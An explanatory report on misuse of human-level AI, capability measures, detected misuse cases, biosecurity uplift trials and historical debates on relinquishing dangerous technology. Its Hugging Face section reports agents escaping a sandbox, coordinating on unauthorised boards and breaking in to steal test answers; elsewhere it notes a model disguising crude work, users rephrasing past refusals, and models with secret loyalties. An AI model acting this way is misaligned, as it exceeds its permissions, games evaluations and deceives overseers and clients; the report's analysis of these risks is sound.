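# Misuse of human-level AI, and whether refusing to build it can prevent the harm

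## What dual use, misuse and human-level AI mean

Human-level AI is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work a skilled person can do, such as repairing software, analysing data, planning an experiment or drafting a contract. Anyone with access to such a system could use it, including people who intend harm and people who are careless. One proposed safeguard is not to build it. How well that would work depends on who else could build, copy or steal the same system, and on what anyone could do to stop them.

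The worry starts from dual use, which means that the same ability can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Teaching a locksmith to open a door without a key, so that he can let in a tenant who has lost hers, also teaches him a skill he could use to burgle the flat.

A common example of dual use in AI is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program reserves space for a hundred characters of a user's name but never checks the length of what the user types. Anyone who reads the code closely enough can find the missing check. The program's owner would then add it, while an intruder would type an overlong name, crafted so that the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory and give the intruder control of the machine. Until they find the flaw, the owner and the intruder do the same work, and so does any AI system that helps them.

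A developer therefore cannot easily leave out the harmful capabilities, and some developers control access instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users, with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want the model for security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, also identifies managing misuse while keeping beneficial science possible as a central difficulty, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes.

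### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person does through an AI system, either on purpose or by ignoring an obvious risk. The intruder with the overlong name is a malicious misuser. A careless misuser may mean no harm. For example, an administrator might give an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps of a task on its own) unrestricted access to a hospital's live records, despite knowing that similar agents have deleted files before. If the agent deletes the records, the administrator has misused it.

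Loss of control is different from misuse. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes it in a summary of the Safety Report as a hypothesised situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. This could happen even if the people who built and ran the system meant no harm and took reasonable care. This report covers malicious and careless misuse rather than loss of control, although the two can overlap, since someone could release an uncontrollable system on purpose.

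According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the Safety Report sorts risks a little differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It has no separate category for careless misuse, which falls between the first two because the harm usually requires both a system that errs and a person who had good reason to expect the error and went ahead.

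### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random weights and runs very large amounts of text and other data through the model. After each batch, a program slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the output better. Later rounds of training reward success at tasks, such as writing code that passes its tests. Inference means running the finished model to produce text, code or actions, without changing the weights.

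Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, and also the chips that supply it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes a vast amount of compute once, and each use afterwards takes very little. People who could never afford to train such a model can therefore easily afford to run it. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, and a million tokens would fill several long novels.

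Who can set limits on a model depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, users send requests over the internet, and the developer can refuse a request, keep records or close an account. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own or rented chips, and train it further until it no longer refuses what its developer taught it to refuse. The developer cannot recall the copies. The Safety Report found misuse harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to IISD. A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can run and retrain it in the same way.

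### Where AI systems stand in December 2026

There is no agreed test for human-level AI, partly because the definition is imprecise. "Most of the intellectual work" requires a list of that work and a decision about how much each item counts, and "a skilled person" might be a new hire or someone with ten years in the job. Ability is also hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Every available score tracks something related to ability, and may distort it.

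The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. In its simplest form the curve is

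*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes how hard a task the model can manage, in units of human working time. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

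The trend is more certain than any single estimate in it. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the errors in those times were as large as the differences between individual people. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR mostly estimated the human times for the new tasks, so this uncertainty matters more for them.

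A long time horizon also demonstrates less ability than it may appear to. The human times come from people new to the task, so a task that takes a freelancer two hours would probably take less time for someone who knows the project. The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that models did worse on messier work. Its staff expect horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

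The models did much worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. They had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved at evaluation design, where the newest models were "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier had been clearly below it.

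In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam criticises the time-horizon charts by comparing estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times the task length that models managed at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Faisal reports that the real lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 27-hour figure is for a success rate of 50% on tidy tasks, so these numbers do not refute it, but they show how much shorter the manageable tasks can be when the work is untidy and the user needs a dependable result.

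The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI directly on paid work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and earned them over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

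When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later, on a budget of $150 per project. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A client would often notice the failures only on inspection. Asked for a bathroom design, one OpenAI model produced a crude 3D design and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that hid how crude it was. Staff at the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of that model's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. They also found that a model's success rate on the index did not fall as projects got longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but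 they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. The time-horizon method assumes that longer tasks are harder, and that assumption seems not to hold outside fields like software.

A third measure supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models averaged 65% of the marks. In an earlier, smaller trial, AI failed every task.

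Overall, the best public models of December 2026 are not yet human-level as defined above, since they still fail on more than half of the index's projects. In software and mathematics, however, they outperform most skilled people. Anthropic reports that its newest model took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Models are strongest on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, because developers can train them on such tasks by rewarding success automatically. Some harmful work is also easy to verify. For example, a break-in either works or fails, and an intruder who can see the result can easily try again. But retrying does not always help. When METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so further attempts made a difference only on the rest.

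### The argument for not building

So far as it rests on misuse, the argument against building human-level AI runs as follows:

1. A human-level AI system would enable people to do grave harm.
2. If no such system exists, nobody can do that harm with one.
3. Therefore a developer that could build such a system should not build it.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim that depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. If a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine and enough time, the absence of the system would not protect anyone. Premise 2 is almost self-evident.

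The conclusion does not follow from the premises. Premise 2 is about a world in which no such system exists, while the conclusion is about the conduct of one developer. The argument needs the unstated premise that nobody else will build the system if this developer doesn't. How much harm refusing averts depends on how likely others are to build it. Suppose the system would do an expected amount of harm *H* once it exists, and that someone else will build an equally dangerous one with probability *q* if this developer refuses. Refusing then averts (1 − *q*)*H*, which falls to zero as *q* approaches one, not counting any benefit from delay.

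Dual use leaves a second gap in the argument. Going from "would enable harm" to "should not build" requires assuming that the harm outweighs the good the same system would do, including finding flaws for owners who want to fix them. Someone could accept every claim about other builders and still reject the conclusion because they doubt this assumption.

The unstated premise, that others will also hold back, is easier or harder to satisfy depending on who refuses. A company that decides not to build human-level AI binds only itself. Its competitors can still build it, its engineers can leave to join them, and its next chief executive can reverse the decision. A country can do more, because its legislature can forbid every developer on its territory to build. But this is still abstention, a decision that doesn't bind the rest of the world, so the premise depends on what other governments allow.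 A worldwide ban would bind everyone and be enforced, so it would not depend on others choosing to hold back. It would need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply.

A ban on human-level AI would also need to define what it forbids. Inspectors cannot measure "human-level", because there is no agreed test for it. The drafters would have to choose something inspectors can measure, such as the compute used in training or a list of dangerous abilities. One argument for a list is that AI ability is so uneven that a system could become dangerous in one field, such as breaking into computers, well before it could do most of what a skilled person can.

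## How people can use human-level AI to cause harm

The argument against building human-level AI assumes that it would enable people to do grave harm. Many people already want to steal, spy or seize power, but most have little success because they lack the skill, manpower or willing accomplices. The harm that human-level AI would add depends on how well it could make up for these shortages.

### Four ways AI adds to a person's power

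The most familiar way human-level AI could help people cause harm is by providing expertise. An extortionist who couldn't program once had to spend years learning or hire a programmer. A human-level system would write the program, explain why it crashed and suggest what to try next. Search engines can provide a textbook but can't diagnose problems in the extortionist's own code.

The system also supplies labour. A romance scammer can keep up perhaps a dozen online conversations at once, while software can keep up thousands. Cheap labour makes more targets worth attacking. If a skilled intruder needed a week to empty a small firm's accounts and got only $1,000, few would bother. If an AI system could do it for $50, they might attack every small firm in the country.

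A person's attention also limits how many operations they can run, because someone who has to approve each step can manage only a few at a time. An agent that needs little direction removes this limit. Its user can set a goal in the evening, read the results in the morning, and run as many operations as they can pay for.

AI can do the work of accomplices. A plot that needs many people is hard to keep secret, because any of them may refuse, have second thoughts or go to the police. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of giving the plot away. A plot with 20 accomplices then has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of staying secret. Replacing 18 of them with AI that doesn't give the plot away would raise that to about 90% (0.95^2), even if the AI did the work no better than they did.

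### Misuse that Anthropic has detected

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which other labs train their models on Claude's outputs. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. All of the operations except one distillation case used models weaker than Anthropic's most capable ones.

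One of the individuals was a French-speaking activist who used Claude in spring 2026 to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14, taking about 140,000 records from a single campaign platform. Some of those records listed people's political opinions. The activist then built a search engine containing tens of millions of rows of stolen data and published it so that anyone could look up people connected to the targeted movement by name. According to Anthropic, a year earlier a campaign against so many victims would have required many skilled operators.

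Other cases show more of a change in speed. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless paid, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another attack, they collected login credentials from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

The clearest example of AI as cheap labour is a dating fraud run by a China-based company. The company advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, but used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 users. The company also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, mainly for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls.

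Governments used AI labour too. In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering on a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards across all three of the country's mobile operators. It can produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order, although Malian law requires one for some of the records. Anthropic banned the subscriber, but the platform runs on local computers with other models, so the ban did not shut it down.

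People stayed in charge of most of these operations, picking the targets, reviewing the results and deciding how to make money from them. Giving the AI more autonomy did not always lead to more damage, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic also found that the attacks were familiar ones, but that the amount of labour and skill they took had changed.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger group of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed,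 and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second half.

About two-thirds of the users used a model to help write malware. Only 54 used one to move through a network after breaking in, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28). We would expect this if the model supplies the skill, but it doesn't prove that the model does.

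Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise in risk. They also included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, and their score does not measure whether an attack succeeded.

Anthropic's cases show that people have already used AI in each of the four ways above, and that a few of them did serious damage. They can't show how common misuse is or how much of it succeeds, because the case studies and the 832 accounts cover only Anthropic users whom the company caught. They leave out users who avoided detection and people who misused open-weight models on their own computers.

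### Rulers and company heads

The need for accomplices also limits people who already have power. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. A president who wants the army to fire on protesters needs soldiers who will do it, and one who wants to rig an election needs officials who will miscount the votes.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, including in established democracies. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the likeliest plotters. Their report, for the research organisation Forethought, identifies three dangers:

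- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. For example, a developer could train a model to serve the developer's chief executive covertly, then sell it to the army.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in areas such as weapons development, persuasion and breaking into computers, and use it to gain power before anyone else could respond.

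Davidson and colleagues describe AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, which is more than human-level AI. Exclusive access to a human-level system would be much less of an advantage, since an opponent could hire human experts. But replacing staff requires only a system about as good as the staff. People who use force are harder to replace, because a system that only does intellectual work would need machines to control a street or guard a prison.

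No one has staged a coup this way, so the argument is a forecast, but some of Anthropic's cases resemble parts of what it predicts. A Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious communities has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit now has fewer people who might object or leak. In Russia, a freelance team used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

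A model can also refuse an order if its developer has trained it to, but its refusal is a weaker check than a person's because the user can ask again. When Claude refused to write a weekly report for a Chinese security service on suppressing unrest, the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to "control". An official who refused might have warned those ten people, or resigned and talked to a journalist.

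The company that trains a model is in an even stronger position, because it can train the model not to refuse. Limits on what customers may do don't protect against the developer's own leaders, who can lift them. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI projects audit their most capable systems for secret loyalties and share them with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider.

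### Why biological misuse is hard to recognise

Anthropic also describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. It did not establish that any of the scientists meant harm.

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's safety filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have made changes to the chikungunya virus that could make it more harmful. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause months of severe pain. Scientists do such research to develop vaccines and treatments, and chikungunya has no licensed treatment. But the applicants planned to do the work at a military research institute. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by the New York Times reporter Volz, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to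 be weaponised."

Misuse is hard to detect because a weapons programme and a vaccine programme may do the same experiments and ask a model the same questions. A weapons developer who knows that AI companies watch for suspicious requests can describe the work as medical research. The scientists may not know its purpose themselves. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest answer about the purpose of their work could have been wrong.

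Secrecy is also an ambiguous sign. The scientists reached Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, and some hid where they were or what they were working on. This could indicate a weapons programme, but a scientist with an innocent project would also have to hide their location to get access. Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

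The amount of help Claude gave varied widely. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but safety filters limited that work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. Another user had the more capable Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

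Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the findings before publication, described them to Volz as "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes further than Anthropic's evidence, since the company explicitly does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic does agree with Weber that only trusted users should have access to the most advanced biological abilities. A filter can check a request but not the intention behind it, so it cannot allow all the useful research while blocking all the dangerous research.

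### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Unlike case studies, controlled trials can show what people would have achieved without AI, because they give similar people the same task with and without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran such a trial in a real laboratory from June to August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

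The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The participants received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. They had to work out the procedures and choose the right materials from a list.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

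With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean AI made success less likely.

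Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for a project by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND. They looked at one task that began with planning, which needs only a computer, and continued at the bench. The original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly but only 12 finished the task, so the obstacle seemed to be a lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or method, and that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who finished were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the original 56.

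The models had made several of the mistakes themselves, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make them. This suggests that repeating the trial might show a larger effect, but it doesn't show how large. For example, the 27 people who used the wrong materials might have failed at the lab work even with the right ones.

AI made a much larger difference to work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence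 interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that experts had tried, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did better on their own than novices did using them, so many of the novices were not getting the most out of them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study's main limitation is that it involved no hands-on work. The groups were also small, everyone knew whether they were using AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online.

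The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) draws the same distinction between digital analysis and laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. If so, a trial on novices tests the group that AI helps less, although novices far outnumber trained biologists.

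Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices wrote plans for recreating a dangerous virus, some with Beam and some with an existing model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. But the comparison is a sensible way to measure uplift, since novices can already use other AI models. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

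The evidence from 2025 therefore gives little support to the claim that AI lets a complete novice make a virus. It is less informative about the models of December 2026, which can do far longer tasks than the models in the trial could. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Carelessness can cause the same kind of harm. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems. The company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had broken in.

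In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) describes how OpenAI tested whether an unreleased model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse. The model broke out of its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

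Many copies of the model took part. The website *The Hugging Face Incident* has data on 1,206 agents that were involved in some way, about 700 of which joined the attack. They coordinated through unauthorised message boards, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*. At least 20 agents considered whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and three considered warning a human. METR looked for evidence that any of them had tried to and found none.

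This was partly a loss of control, since the agents did something nobody had asked for. It was also careless misuse. OpenAI knew it was testing thousands of agents, without their usual safeguards, on their ability to break into computers, so an escape was an obvious risk. In its defence, OpenAI put the agents in a sandbox without internet access, which shows it had foreseen the danger, but the sandbox was not good enough for the model it was testing.

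None of the agents warned anyone, which is also relevant to the point about accomplices. If 700 people had joined the attack, each with an independent 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that nobody would do so would have been less than 0.1%. Copies of one model do not decide independently, so adding more of them does not make a warning much more likely.

The model was not on sale when this happened. A developer can still cause harm with a dangerous system it keeps from the public, so withholding a model is less safe than never building it.

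### Whether intelligence is what attackers lack

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that human-level AI would enable grave harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that materials, practical skill and institutions limit harm more than intelligence does. Someone with perfect instructions for a weapon still has to buy ingredients from suppliers who may ask questions, do delicate work by hand and avoid attracting attention for months. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. If they are right, a more intelligent assistant adds little to the danger, and guarding the materials would prevent more harm than refusing to build the assistant.

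AI can do skilled work for a harmful project without making the project succeed, and several of Anthropic's cases support this. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired one rocket, and the test appears to have failed. A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded.

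*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that some of these obstacles are lower than they look. It distinguishes expert judgment from routine laboratory technique. Expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment failed in a way nobody has documented, takes years to acquire. Routine techniques take days or weeks, and the paper, whose authors include scientists at SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only these. As evidence that ordinary people can learn them, it cites the 131,500 biology and biomedicine degrees that US universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms.

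Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so the figures do not show that someone could learn alone and in secret. The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closer to that situation, and it supports both sides. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, many more than the researchers expected. But hardly anyone in either group completed the core tasks, even though the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

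AI may also help people get around the other obstacles. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries who could supply European goods despite export controls, and to write to suppliers in three languages without naming the real customer. This work was clerical, but it was meant to evade the restrictions that the objection relies on.

The objection is strongest for weapons that someone has to make, and for people who start with nothing. It is much weaker for break-ins, fraud and surveillance, which are done on computers and mainly take skill and time. It is also weak for governments, which already have laboratories, suppliers and legal powers. Mali's intelligence service, for example, had access to the country's phone networks, and the consultant and Claude added the engineering.

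## Why one builder's refusal does not stop the others

A developer who refuses to build human-level AI leaves every other developer free to build it. People have argued since the 1980s about whether this kind of refusal achieves anything. The early texts were more about nanotechnology than AI, but they already contain most of the arguments that AI companies and their critics use today.

### Drexler's four ways to stop research

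In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Drexler (1986) described assemblers, machines too small to see that would build things atom by atom. He worried most about an assembler that could copy itself and spread, and he thought advanced AI would bring dangers on a similar scale. In the chapter "Strategies and Survival", he considered four ways to stop such research and rejected them all.

Individuals can decline to do the research. Drexler spends only a few sentences on this option, arguing that most people do no research anyway and that others will carry on the work of those who give it up.

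Drexler thinks it would be worse than useless for a country to forbid AI research on its own territory. Stopping a local polluter makes the local air cleaner, but a country that stops its own AI research is still exposed to everyone else's. A popular movement can force a halt only where the people hold power, so the most it could achieve is to stop the democracies and leave a more repressive state in the lead. Drexler finds nuclear disarmament easier to defend, because nuclear weapons can destroy a country but can't be used to occupy or govern it. He thinks an aggressive state could use AI and nanotechnology to occupy and govern other countries.

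Drexler calls a worldwide ban agreed by governments more promising, but he sees two obstacles. Ordinary computing leads to AI in small steps, each with some benefit, so negotiators would find no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because software is intangible, unlike a nuclear reactor, and nobody could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough.

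The last option is for one power to stop the others by force. It would have to conquer its nuclear-armed rivals, monitor the whole world continuously, and give up its own research even though nobody could compel it to. Drexler concludes that only "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could hold off independent development indefinitely, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as the technology.

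He still wanted activists to press for delay, as long as they chose their targets carefully. The democracies were ahead, and he hoped they would use their lead to build defences before anyone else could build the weapons.

In 2026, nobody in a basement has the compute to train a frontier model, so inspection is less hopeless for AI than Drexler supposed, at least until costs fall much further. He also expected assemblers to be built, but forty years later nobody has built one, although no treaty forbids it. Perhaps assemblers are much harder to build than he thought, or too few people have tried. "Others will carry on the work" was a poor way to predict when the technology would arrive.

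### Joy, Kurzweil and More on relinquishment

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared many of Drexler's fears but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and closely guarded information. He expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He also rejected Drexler's main defence, an artificial immune system against dangerous replicators, because it might attack the living things it was meant to protect. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

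Joy's model was the unilateral and unconditional American decision to give up biological weapons. He explains that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so an American programme would have helped to arm America's enemies. This reason for refusing holds even if nobody else refuses. The Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret programme, but it could not steal discoveries that the United States had never made.

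A refusal therefore achieves most when the developer who refuses is ahead, because the others then have to do all the work of discovery themselves. If a developer in fifth place refuses, it withholds only what its rivals already have.

Joy called for verification like that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He also called for scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. He acknowledged that verification is harder the more closely the forbidden work resembles legitimate work. In dual-use AI research, the two are often indistinguishable.

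The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the dangers. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that abandoning a broad field would push it underground, leaving the deadly expertise to the least responsible people. A field such as nanotechnology is also hard to abandon because it is made up of many separate projects with different goals. Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would continue with the field but give up its most dangerous products. For example, they would not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Any other self-copying machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

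This approach is easier to accept than Joy's proposal because people keep most of the benefits, but it is harder to apply to AI. A nanotechnologist can leave out the part that lets a machine copy itself, but an AI developer can't easily leave out the ability to attack software while keeping the ability to repair it.

In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More objects to relinquishment altogether. He writes that six billion people will never all agree to give up technologies that offer wealth, health and military power. He calls voluntary relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and says that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". If only some people relinquish, he expects a worse result than if nobody does, because responsible people would give up the technologies while people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian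 ambition" would not. He thinks Kurzweil's version has the same weakness, since careless or malevolent developers would ignore it. He concludes that open societies should speed up development.

More also thinks relinquishment would be wrong even if it worked. Billions of people suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure, and he describes ageing and death as the extinction of humanity one person at a time. He compares Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that belief in God is the best bet because it demands little and might avoid eternal damnation. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only if we ignore the people who would die without the cures.

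More's choice between utopia and dystopia is too narrow. Governments already enforce many rules without unanimous consent or total surveillance, because they can concentrate on the few places where a violation is possible. Whether they could enforce a rule against building AI that way depends on how many places it could be built in and how visible those places are. If building it takes a data centre, enforcement would resemble inspecting factories, but if a laptop is enough, More is right that the rule would need either unanimous consent or total surveillance.

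### How many builders have to cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has written about the dangers of AI since around 2000, made this dependence on numbers explicit. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorts strategies by how much cooperation they require:

- A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. Speeding up a useful technology is an example.
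- A majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, but it can survive a few who don't. Slowing a technology down usually requires this.
- A unanimous strategy fails if even one actor defects. Yudkowsky puts halting a technology in this class, and calls such a strategy impossible.

He compares relying on unanimity to dealing cards from a deck. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs, however many harmless cards come first. Building only AI systems with deliberately limited abilities would not help either, unless those systems could stop someone else's system that lacked such limits.

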